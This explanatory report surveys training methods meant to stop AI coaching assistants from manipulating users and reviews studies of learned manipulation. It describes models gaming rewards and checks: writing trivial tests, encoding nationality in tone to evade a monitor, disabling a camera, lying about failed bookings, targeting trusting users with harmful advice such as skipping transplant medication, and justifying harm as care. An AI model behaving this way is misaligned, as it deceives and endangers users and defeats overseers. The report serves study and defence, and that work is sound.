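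In their experiment, 4,088 Americans talked with one of six language models about either 65 policy proposals or, as a control, travel. Across proposals, the average shifts in opinion after discussing policy were positively associated with the shifts in the polls, and the control group showed no such association. But the chatbots did not reproduce another effect of deliberation in the polls, which had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

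Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to train models to match the polls, because a model could produce the same shifts by very different means. They also compare average opinions about policy, where many people face the same question. A coaching company could similarly compare its users with people who had worked with good human coaches. It would then no longer treat all change as suspect, but how the average client of a good coach changes would still be a poor guide to whether this particular nurse should give up on teaching.

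## Training methods that remove the reward for influence

A penalty on preference shifts reduces the coach's reward for changing the nurse's preferences, but the coach still gains if the change raises the score by more than the penalty. An alternative is to train the coach so that changing her preferences adds nothing to its reward. This removes the incentive to talk the nurse out of teaching. Unlike a penalty, though, it gives the coach no incentive to avoid doing so by accident.

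### Leaving out reward that comes through the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, take this approach. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A user's preferences usually meet both conditions. Their path-specific objective leaves out any reward that the system gets by changing the delicate state. To train the coach on it, the company would:

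1. Mark the delicate state, such as the nurse's ambition to teach.
2. Choose a default action, such as avoiding the subject, and work out how the delicate state would develop after it. This is the baseline.
3. For each action the coach might take, compute the total reward as if everything else had responded to the action but the delicate state had followed the baseline.
4. Train the coach to maximize that total.

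If U is the total reward, a the action and Z the delicate state, training maximizes

expected U(a, Z after the default action)

whereas ordinary training maximizes expected U(a, Z after a).

In the invented four-week scores, talking the nurse out of teaching drops from 29 points to 20, because 9 of those came from the nurse's ambition fading. Assuming that pressing the nurse to apply leaves the ambition unchanged, it keeps its 26 points and becomes the highest-scoring policy. Praising the nurse before the survey keeps its 25 points because it works through the nurse's mood, which the company hasn't marked as delicate.

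Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, next to a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge into the person | Reward 0, person falls into the river | Nothing happens |

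An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and gets a reward of 10. If the designers instead mark the person's position as delicate, rewards are computed as if the person had stayed on the path. The short way then earns nothing, even after a push, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. In this example the designers could simply have penalized pushing, but protecting preferences that way would require a penalty for every bad way to change someone, and nobody has a complete list of those.

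The researchers also tried an agent that took a random action 10% of the time and so sometimes barged by accident. Once the person was in the river, the agent took the short way. Its average reward rose to 1.43, but fell to 0.9 when the researchers subtracted 11 points each time it barged. A coach trained like this would adapt if the nurse stopped wanting to teach. That is welcome if the nurse decided this independently, but less so if a careless remark by the coach caused it.

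The company could prevent this by fixing the baseline at what the nurse wanted in January, but the objective would then be close to initial reward, with the same risk of lock-in. If the company instead resets the baseline to the nurse's current preferences at each decision, many small accidents can add up without ever affecting the reward.

### Less drift, but not none

Farquhar and colleagues then tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' news recommender simulation, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see and copies of the best recommenders regularly replace the worst. They marked users' interests as delicate, but not users' loyalty (how often they came back), because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. When choosing which recommenders to copy, they calculated clicks as if users' interests had followed a baseline.

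The experiments tested three baselines: users' initial interests, their interests under a random recommender, and a simple rule by which each user's favourite topic grew slightly more popular at every step. Across 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in interests, and the random recommender was slightly more effective than the others. Accuracy hardly changed, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping, which rotates recommenders between groups of users, reduced drift at first but increased it by the end.

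Interests still drifted under every baseline, and even a random recommender caused some drift. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics, which in this simulation narrows their interests whether or not the recommender is rewarded for it. The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people hear arguments from many sides. This argument is weaker for a tired nurse who discusses the future mainly with one coach.

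### What the company has to know

The company needs a correct causal diagram. If it marks the nurse's ambition to teach as delicate but leaves out what the nurse expects from friendship, the coach can still gain reward by lowering those expectations. Marking everything the nurse knows as delicate would also remove the reward for sharing useful information, such as a grant for trainee teachers, because the reward would be calculated as if the nurse had never learned of it.

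The method also needs a baseline that doesn't depend on what the coach does. If the baseline is estimated from users of an earlier coach that wore down people's ambitions, the new coach still gains nothing by wearing them down itself. But training would reward it for coaching a nurse as if the nurse had already given up on teaching, so it might stop helping with the application.

Even a perfect diagram doesn't give the size of path-specific effects, and beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't identify them. The company can observe nurses with the coach and nurses without it, but it can't observe a nurse who gets the coaching and still has the ambitions they would have had without it. It therefore needs a simulator or further assumptions, and it also has to infer preferences that it can't observe directly.

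### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

*MONA*, the short-sighted training method from Google DeepMind, needs no model of the user's preferences. It adds an approval score to each action's immediate reward. An overseer sets this score by judging how useful the action will be later, and must not base it on what happened afterwards. The coach can still learn plans whose benefits take months to appear, but only if the overseer can see why they should work.

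The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial tasks, giving both the same feedback.

- **Coding.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, with a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests. Asked to sort a list, it tested the same sorted list ten times and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA version got less reward but did better on tests it hadn't written.
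- **Loans.** A model summarized loan applications and then decided on them from its summaries, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The correct answers matched applicants' finances 70% of the time and their nationality every time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA came close to that. Ordinary training exceeded it by describing applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone, which the monitor missed.
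- **Boxes.** An agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, but could earn double by first blocking a camera. In the published results for neural networks, which Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, re-examined, ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time and MONA never did. MONA did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

The loan task is the closest to coaching, because the model learned to influence a later decision through tone alone.

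MONA would remove the coach's main reason to talk the nurse out of teaching, which is that lower standards raise the scores in later weeks. It wouldn't stop praise, because in the first week of the invented scores, praise scores 7 and pressing the nurse to apply scores 4. The overseer's approval would have to favour pressing by more than 3 points to give it the higher total. *MONA* states that the method can't prevent sycophancy that pays off within a single step.

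The overseer can also be influenced. If the nurse gives the approval, the coach gains by making each suggestion sound wise. An experienced human coach who reads the conversations would be harder to sway, but might not object to a week when teaching never came up. The company could show this overseer the goals the nurse set in January.

Training a model to predict long-term wellbeing and letting it give the approval, much as Anderson and colleagues suggest for their wellbeing mode, could bring back the reward for influence. If past users scored higher after giving up an ambition, an accurate predictor would approve of the conversations that led them to do so. The DeepMind researchers saw something similar in the loan task. When they based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the summaries again carried hidden signs of nationality.

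Good approval is also hard to automate. Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the box task with simple learned classifiers. The best run never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once. The lack of cheating is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that can barely do the task has few chances to cheat.

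Even with a good overseer, MONA somewhat reduces performance, because the coach can't learn a helpful approach that no overseer would have predicted. In January 2025, its developers thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. The case for a short horizon seems stronger for a coach that talks to the same person for a year, since slow influence is the main worry.

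### Feedback after simulated consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem. Someone who rates advice right after getting it has to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser can make that guess too optimistic. In the paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the user does next and what results, and the evaluator sees this simulation before rating the advice.

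One test of simulated hindsight used a shopping chatbot. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. Utility was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In one set of simulations, training on immediate ratings pushed satisfaction close to its maximum, but utility fell to −0.71 because the chatbot learned to claim features that the products lacked. With simulated hindsight, utility was 0.18, and it was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model did the simulating.

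Liang and colleagues then ran a study in which 200 people used chatbots trained in one of these two ways. After choosing a product, buyers found out whether it met their requirement.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before finding out (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after finding out (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
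| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is good evidence that hindsight reduces one kind of distorted report, in which people are happy only because they expect too much. The study shows little about preference shifts because it assigned people requirements that the chatbot couldn't change. The supporting theory, which also treats preferences as fixed, includes a proof that an evaluator's choices approach the ideal ones as the simulated period gets longer, because the part of the future that the evaluator can't see matters less.

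If the company simulated a year of coaching and had the simulated nurse rate it, the company would in effect be using final reward, and the coach could still earn a high rating by lowering the nurse's standards. An evaluator who judged the coaching by the nurse's January goals would notice that the nurse still wasn't teaching, but would also penalize a reasonable change of mind.

The chatbot might also influence the simulation. Liang and colleagues argue that it can't sway the simulated outcome if the simulator doesn't see the conversation. That works in a shop, where the simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution. But how the nurse's year goes depends largely on what the coach says, so the simulator has to see the conversation, and a speech about the joys of nursing might sway the simulated outcome as well as the nurse.

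*MONA* objects to hindsight for a related reason. When evaluators see the outcome, they reward whatever produced it, including multi-step strategies that nobody understands. The paper recommends judging actions before their outcomes are known and dealing with sycophancy by other means. The evidence favors hindsight for a single purchase with a checkable result, but the objection carries more weight for a year of coaching, because the apparent success may itself be the result of influence.

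### Keeping users' ratings out of training

The company could also use the Sunday score only to evaluate the coach, and train on something else. *MONA* gives a reason for this by comparing training against a weak monitor to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria. A coach never trained on the score has had no chance to learn how to distort it. As with A/B tests, this protection weakens if the company keeps whichever version scores best.

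Outside raters are the obvious substitute for users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people prefer the more agreeable of two chatbot answers. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, people preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one when a user's claim about a moral or personal matter was wrong. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries, they preferred it 2.3 points less often. The datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so the choice of raters may not explain the whole gap. Neither study compared a coach trained on its users' ratings with one trained without them, which would be the direct test.

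Replacing people with an AI judge can bring flattery back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rule for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained versions of a small model on rules that favoured each of 20 values, and others on rules that favoured its opposite. Models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to favour the opposites. The researchers had picked values likely to show this effect, and among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Still, a company that tells its judge to reward a "supportive" coach should check which answers the judge rewards.

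Asking the judge to compare answers may not help either. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models learned to exploit an AI judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it assessed each solution separately.

Without users' ratings, the coach loses information that only users have. An outside rater can judge whether sleep advice sounds sensible, but only the nurse knows whether it worked. Outside raters also have to read private conversations, which many users won't allow.

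### Limiting what the coach knows about the user

A coach that doesn't know when the nurse is most tired can't pick that moment to raise a difficult subject. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 language models on messages that invited inappropriate agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. A matching profile placed directly before the message raised such agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

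Removing the profile solves only part of the problem, because conversations reveal much the same information. A long earlier conversation about personal matters raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points even without a profile. The experiment used synthetic users and measured agreement rather than lasting changes in what users wanted. It also didn't test whether hiding information during training changes what a model learns.

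Good coaching also needs personal details, since sleep advice that ignores night shifts is useless to a nurse who works them. As a compromise, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out the user's profile when a task calls for correction or disagreement.

Users could also control the information themselves. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) presents algorithms that alter a person's data before a self-interested company's system learns from it, so that the model serves the person better. This works only if the company also gains from keeping the user satisfied. The company may try to undo the changes, and most people would need software to alter their data.

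### Averaging rewards across users

Suppose the coach's reward is the average Sunday score of 1,000 users. A trick that raises only the nurse's score, by 3 points, adds 0.003 to the reward. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, the average varies by about 0.06 through chance, so training would hardly reinforce the trick. But a trick that raises everyone's score by 3 still adds 3 to the reward. Averaging therefore discourages tactics that exploit one person's weaknesses, but not flattery that works on nearly everyone.

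Averaging across users hides what helps an individual as well as what manipulates them. If most users do better with gentle encouragement but one nurse needs blunt questions, the average favours gentle encouragement. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues against averaging but acknowledges that personalization is also dangerous, because a model that knows someone's values and emotional vulnerabilities can tailor its persuasion to them and gradually shift what they want.

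### Newer methods

Some recent methods leave the flawed reward in place and try to limit what a model learns from it. Inoculation prompting (2025) adds an instruction during training that openly justifies the bad behaviour. The coach might train with the instruction "get the highest Sunday score you can by any means" and then work without it. Developers hope it will associate manipulation with the instruction and stop manipulating once the instruction is removed. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead labels training examples by how they were evaluated, so that the model can learn how weak feedback relates to the behaviour its developers want. The coach could then learn from many Sunday scores and a few careful expert reviews, and work as if an expert were reviewing it. The experiments so far are small proofs of concept, and neither method would help if the coach failed to distinguish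 training with the instruction from work without it, or Sunday scores from expert reviews.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) rewards balance directly. A judge rates the slant of each answer from 1 to 5, and the model earns 4 points for a balanced answer, 2 for a slight slant and 1 for a strong one. A coaching company could adapt this by inventing pairs of users, such as a nurse who wants to teach and a teacher who wants to nurse, and rewarding its AI coach for encouraging both equally. This would penalise a coach that favours nursing, but not one that discourages everyone from changing careers.

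Several of these methods work better together. A short horizon removes the reward for slow shifts, and outside approval removes the reward for praising the nurse just before the survey. The company could train the coach with both and use the Sunday score only as a check. The people or models that give the approval would be the remaining weak point, so they need a record of what the nurse asked for and which subjects the coach has stopped raising.

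| Method | What it assumes | Does it block distorted reports? | Does it block lowered standards? | Does it block real improvement? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | A correct diagram and baseline, and harmless accidents | Only if the company marks mood as delicate | Removes the incentive but allows accidents | Yes, where help works through the delicate state | Toy example and simulated recommender (Farquhar and colleagues) |
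| Short horizon with approval | An overseer who can judge each step in advance | Not within a single step | Slow shifts, unless the overseer favours them | Yes, where the overseer can't foresee it | Three artificial tasks (*MONA*) and a small follow-up (Heath) |
| Simulated hindsight | A good simulator and a user whose wants stay fixed | Those based on false hopes | Not if the changed user does the rating | No, if the simulator predicts it | Simulations and a study with 200 people (Liang and colleagues) |
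| Ratings for evaluation only | A better source of reward, and no selection by rating | Mostly | Only if the new raters object | Yes, where only the user can see it | Indirect, from comparisons of raters (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) |
| Less information about the user | Conversations that don't reveal the same facts | Partly | Partly | Yes, where help has to be personal | Tests of 14 finished models, none of training (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) |
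| Rewards averaged across users | Weaknesses that differ between people | Only tactics aimed at individuals | Only tactics aimed at individuals | Yes, where people need different help | Arguments only |
| Evaluation labels | A model that keeps situations apart | Possibly | Possibly | Probably not | Two small experiments (*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*) |

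## Testing a trained assistant for learned manipulation

Whichever training method the company picks, it still has to find out what its coach learned. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) gives an idea of what it might find. Williams, Carroll and colleagues took a chatbot that behaved well, trained it on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users, and then looked at how it treated them.

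### A chatbot trained on thumbs up

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Ordinary RLHF compares answers to the same prompt, but users usually rate a single answer. The researchers therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which works with single answers marked good or bad. It makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely, while keeping the model fairly close to an earlier copy of itself. They repeated it in rounds:

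1. The current model talks with simulated users in situations it hasn't seen before.
2. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. KTO updates the model on these examples, and the next round starts with the updated model.

The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations across 28 sub-environments in four settings.

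| Setting | Sub-environments | Opening situations | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12, such as gambling, drinking and anger | 76,800 | Support for what the user is tempted to do | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | 4, such as flights and restaurants | 12,800 | Not hearing that the booking failed | To lie about it, or steer the user away from booking |
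| Advice on risky acts | 8, such as smoking and skipping medication | 25,600 | A risky act that the user goes on to enjoy | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | 4, from socialist to alt-right | 12,800 | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model gave almost no harmful answers except in the setting about risky acts. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because KTO has no special means of searching for new tactics and can only reinforce answers the model happens to produce, and safety training had taught the model to avoid the highest-rewarded ones. In one conversation, a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The trained model replied that one dose surely wouldn't make a huge difference,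 and congratulated the patient afterwards.

The researchers also ran the training on three Gemma-2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion parameters. An early version of the study used a different algorithm, which trained the model to imitate only the best-rated conversations. This algorithm produced similar results, but more slowly and less reliably. That fits the researchers' view that the feedback causes the manipulation, rather than KTO.

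Most of this is feedback gaming, the second of the three ways a score can rise. Williams and colleagues chose that term and reserved "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in what people want. The conversations in their study lasted only one or two exchanges, which left little time for such changes.

### Two users in a hundred

In the therapy setting, many people would rate an uncomfortable truth higher than bad advice, so the researchers created two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when the chatbot supported their harmful plans, and the others gave high ratings for appropriate help. The chatbot also saw a short record of each user, like the memory that commercial assistants keep. For gameable users, the record included traits such as believing that the chatbot's advice is infallible.

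Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to treat them badly and the rest well. The researchers illustrated this with two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at a colleague and snapped at his wife. Their records differed only in the character traits, and both versions sent the same opening message. The chatbot praised the independent version for facing up to his anger and offered to explore its causes. It told the trusting version that his staff were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

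A little algebra shows when targeting pays. Suppose that backing a harmful plan raises the rating by g if the user is gameable and lowers it by l if not. If p is the probability that this user is gameable, given everything the model has seen, then backing the plan pays when

p × g > (1 − p) × l

If g and l are equal, p has to exceed one half. With 2% of users gameable, the odds that a given user is gameable start at 1 to 49, so a clue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. The researchers wrote such clues into the experiment's records, but real clues are usually weaker. If l, the loss with the wrong user, is only a tenth as large for a milder tactic such as flattery, a clue that is five times as common is enough. One would therefore expect mild manipulation to spread much further than extreme manipulation, which should be rare and narrowly aimed.

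Follow-up experiments, with half of the users gameable, varied the clue.

| How gameable users differed from others | Result |
|---|---|
| Clear hints in the first message, with no record | The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the record |
| Subtle hints in the first message | It struggled to tell users apart after one message, but not after two |
| No difference at the start | It acted harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with others |
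| Favourite colour, red or blue | It learned faster than with the record of traits |

The third result shows that the model can assess people by probing them during a conversation. Targeting also affected the other users, since one in five conversations with them went wrong too. The colour result matters most for anyone designing a test, because testers are unlikely to check whether a coach treats people who like red differently. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" in a record may have slowed learning by making the model more careful.

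*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study, is more cautious. It states that training *can* produce targeting, depending partly on how easy gameable users are to identify. It also notes that paid raters have an advantage, because a model usually has no information about the person rating it and can exploit only weaknesses that raters share.

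### Safety data and filters

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

The second was to have GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions:

- a plain question about whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful
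- the same question with a list of principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with anything above 2 removed
- the plain question, but with the removed conversations used as bad examples

Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining the best features of two versions didn't combine their benefits. In therapy talk and politics, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, yet the model still became harmful. It had trained only on borderline cases that the filter accepted, and seems to have gone further in the same direction. In the booking and risky-act settings, the filter let much of the manipulation through. This happened for bookings even though the researchers had shown the filter the failed attempt and told it explicitly that hiding errors from the user counts as deception.

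The booking results are a warning for the coaching company. Filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. When a user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival and the system returned an error, the model didn't mention the error. It said that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. Of the behaviors in the experiment, this is the closest to talking the nurse out of teaching, because the model couldn't give users what they wanted and encouraged them to want less. It's also harder to catch than a false booking, which the user will discover at the door, because a user who has lost interest may never learn that the booking failed.

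In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole. As long as the incentive remains, removing one tactic makes room for another, and the tactics that survive are those the detector misses. The published figures may also overstate how well the filters work, because GPT-4o-mini did most of the scoring of the trained models as well as the filtering, and a tactic it missed the first time could get past it again.

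### What the standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues tested the trained models on three public benchmarks. The first measures how much a model's quiz answers change when the user suggests an answer. The second measures how much its feedback on a poem, argument or solution depends on what the user says about the work. The third measures how often at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three.

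| Model | Quiz answers | Feedback on work | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on risky acts | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

A careful tester might notice the rise from 0.14 to 0.21, but would be unlikely to guess from it that the model now encourages addicts to relapse. The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original on every test. The model trained with safety data scored much better, although it still behaved badly in therapy conversations. A company that relied on these benchmarks would have concluded that the safety data worked.

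The harmful behaviour spread beyond the exact situations used in training to new topics within a setting and sometimes to other settings. For example, a model trained on risky acts also lied about bookings. The benchmarks probably missed the behaviour because their prompts contain none of the cues that trigger it. This explanation doesn't require the model to have recognized a test and changed its behaviour.

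### Harm justified by the user's wellbeing

The researchers also asked trained therapy models to write out their reasoning before answering, which the models hadn't done in training. In their reasoning, the models mostly presented the harmful advice as good for the user. With a patient who had been off methamphetamine for three days, one model wrote that it had a duty to help the patient feel "worthy and hopeful", and recommended the drug as the way to do it. In a more extreme case, the record stated that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill this user, yet only one answer in 20 advised against it. This was the only case the researchers looked at where writing out the reasoning led to any safe advice.

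Williams and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" caused by reinforcement learning. In a few cases, the reasoning openly described exploiting the user's dependence. But these texts are weak evidence of what actually drives the model, because a model may make up motives when pressed for them. The model's explanations were so shallow at first that the researchers wrote what they call a very extreme prompt, which repeatedly pressed it for deeper motives.

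The coaching company shouldn't expect to catch manipulation by searching the coach's reasoning for bad intentions, because a coach that has learned to talk people out of their ambitions could describe this as care and, in some sense, be sincere. Asking the coach about its principles is no better. The trained model answered that recommending drugs is never excusable, but continued to recommend them to trusting users. The company also can't let the coach manipulate users whenever the coach judges that doing so helps them.

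### How much the experiment proves

The simulated users followed their instructions. In the sub-environment on overspending, for example, the instructions specified that gameable users would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. The booking system always failed, and risky acts always turned out pleasantly. The experiment therefore can't show how many real people reward harmful advice, but it shows that if some do, training leads the chatbot to find them.

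Some plausibly do, at least for mild forms. In the *Science* experiments described earlier, people gave higher ratings to a chatbot that took their side. Williams and colleagues also noticed that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something terrible involved chatbots from companies known to train on user feedback. They don't claim that the training caused those cases, and a handful of news reports couldn't establish that it did.

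The short conversations are a more serious limitation when testing a coach, because they reveal little about influence that takes months. The training method was also simple, and the researchers expected better methods to make manipulation more effective.

In the 2% experiment, the model treated the other 98% of users well. This answers the common objection that the model simply got worse in general because any further training can wear away safety training. A general decline would have affected how it treated everyone.

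### Training on real reactions

Meta has tried something similar with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) based a reward on the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. They trained a model on a million examples to predict hearts, then added its prediction to the reward for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions on live traffic, with at least a million prompts each.

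| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that got a heart, compared with the first version | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with the first version | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The last row covers feedback gaming. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The model learned to say goodbye, and at the higher weight it sometimes did so turn after turn while the user was still talking. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In a coach this would be a real loss, and easy to overlook because the replies also became more cheerful.

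The 28% increase amounts to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller increase only just reached significance (p = 0.034) and might not pass a stricter test. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions but calculated significance as if every prompt were independent, even though one person can send many prompts.

The researchers didn't set out to look for manipulation, but some of their results give reasons to look for it. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be most open to influence. The model that predicted hearts gave low scores to some justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The researchers broke the results down by type of conversation, which wouldn't show whether the chatbot had begun to treat some people worse than others.

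Han and colleagues propose counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. This resembles the earlier idea of rewarding whichever of two measures has risen less, and would probably stop the needless goodbyes. It would do less to prevent warm, useless replies that also get a high helpfulness score from the second model.

### Training on simulated feelings

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward closer to wellbeing. Researchers at Tencent trained a 7-billion-parameter model to support people in distress. The people were again simulated, this time by a model that estimates how the person would feel after each reply and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward was the score at the end of a conversation of up to ten turns.

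On a test with the same kind of simulated people, the average final score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the best commercial models of the time. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Mathematics and coding skills hardly changed. On everyday small talk, which wasn't part of the training, the score rose from 37.8 to 62.1.

Praise and empathy became much more frequent during training, while advice remained rare. Wang and colleagues describe this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, and call advice a "low-effort" shortcut that the reward discouraged. Two results support their view. The little advice their best model gave lowered people's mood at the start of training but raised it by the end, which suggests better timing. A separate AI judge also rated the models as better at crafting solutions after training.

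A model that has learned to please would be expected to show the same pattern. People in distress often do want to be heard first, but a reward that stops at the end of the conversation fully counts praise that feels good tonight and ignores an application the nurse sends off next week. The researchers' main check for gaming was whether the model had raised its score by writing longer replies, and it had not. This check doesn't show whether the praise was deserved, or whether the model agreed with people it should have contradicted. The high score on the main test can't settle this either, because the test uses the same measure as the reward.

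*RLVER* rewarded simulated mood, Meta rewarded heart reactions, and Williams and colleagues rewarded simulated satisfaction. None of them rewarded how a real person's life was going months later. The models clearly gamed the reward in the Meta and Williams cases. In *RLVER*, gaming would have looked the same as success on the tests.

### Manipulation evaluations in 2026

Developers have begun to test for manipulation directly. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies that grew out of tests the company had reported when it released Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers separately measured *propensity*, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and *efficacy*, which is how far it changes what people believe and do. To measure efficacy, they gave participants decisions with real stakes, so they didn't have to rely on what people said they would do.

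A coaching company should want both numbers, since the first predicted the second poorly. Neither these studies nor Hewitt and colleagues' comparison with deliberative polls can isolate the effect of a particular reward, because they all used finished models. The company could run the same study designs on its coach before and after training it on Sunday scores, leaving out the hidden goal that Akbulut and colleagues gave their model.

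### A test for the coach

The failures above suggest a procedure that the company can carry out before release.

1. **Keep the old version.** Save a copy of the coach from just before it was trained on the Sunday score. Without it, nobody can say whether the training caused a given fault.
2. **Use the training situations.** Take test conversations from the same source as the training conversations, but hold them back from training. Public benchmarks are unlikely to contain the clues that matter. Outside auditors will need access to this material, because only the developer has it.
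3. **Create twins.** Copy a user's record and change a single trait. One nurse "takes time to decide", and the other "finds it hard to say no after a night shift".
4. **Let the conversations run.** Use at least several exchanges, and preferably several simulated weeks, since a coach can find out during a conversation what the record doesn't reveal. Some twins should have identical records and differ only in how they respond.
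5. **Count things that can be checked.** Judges did badly when asked whether a reply was harmful. It's easier to establish whether the reply mentioned the failed booking. For the coach, one can count how often it brings up teaching while teaching is still on the nurse's list of goals, and how often praise comes just before the Sunday question.
6. **Report each group separately.** An average over all users will hide the result.

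Suppose that, before training, the coach talks people out of a goal in 2% of conversations. Training then raises that rate to 30% for the 2% of users who are easily swayed and doesn't change it for the rest.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easily swayed users | 2% | 30% |
| Other users | 2% | 2% |
| All users | 2% | 2.56% |

In a random sample of 1,000 conversations with each version, the company would find about 20 cases before and 26 after, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 100 conversations per version, all with easily swayed twins, it would find about 2 before and 30 after. The smaller test is far more informative because it includes only the kind of user with whom the assistant's behavior changed most.

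The hard part is choosing which traits to test. The company can start with those that plausibly make people easier to influence, such as loneliness, exhaustion and strong trust in the coach. The experiment with favourite colours shows why it shouldn't stop there. It could also search its training data for groups whose scores rose unusually fast, and build twins around whatever distinguishes them. Fast-rising scores may mean that the coach is especially good for those people, so they justify reading the conversations but not blocking the release.

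A good coach is gentler with an anxious person than with a confident one, so a difference between twins isn't proof of manipulation either. One way to judge the difference is to show both replies to experienced coaches, without saying which twin got which, and ask whether each reply would be acceptable for the other twin. A softer tone would pass this test, but the advice to the trusting restaurant owner would fail at once.

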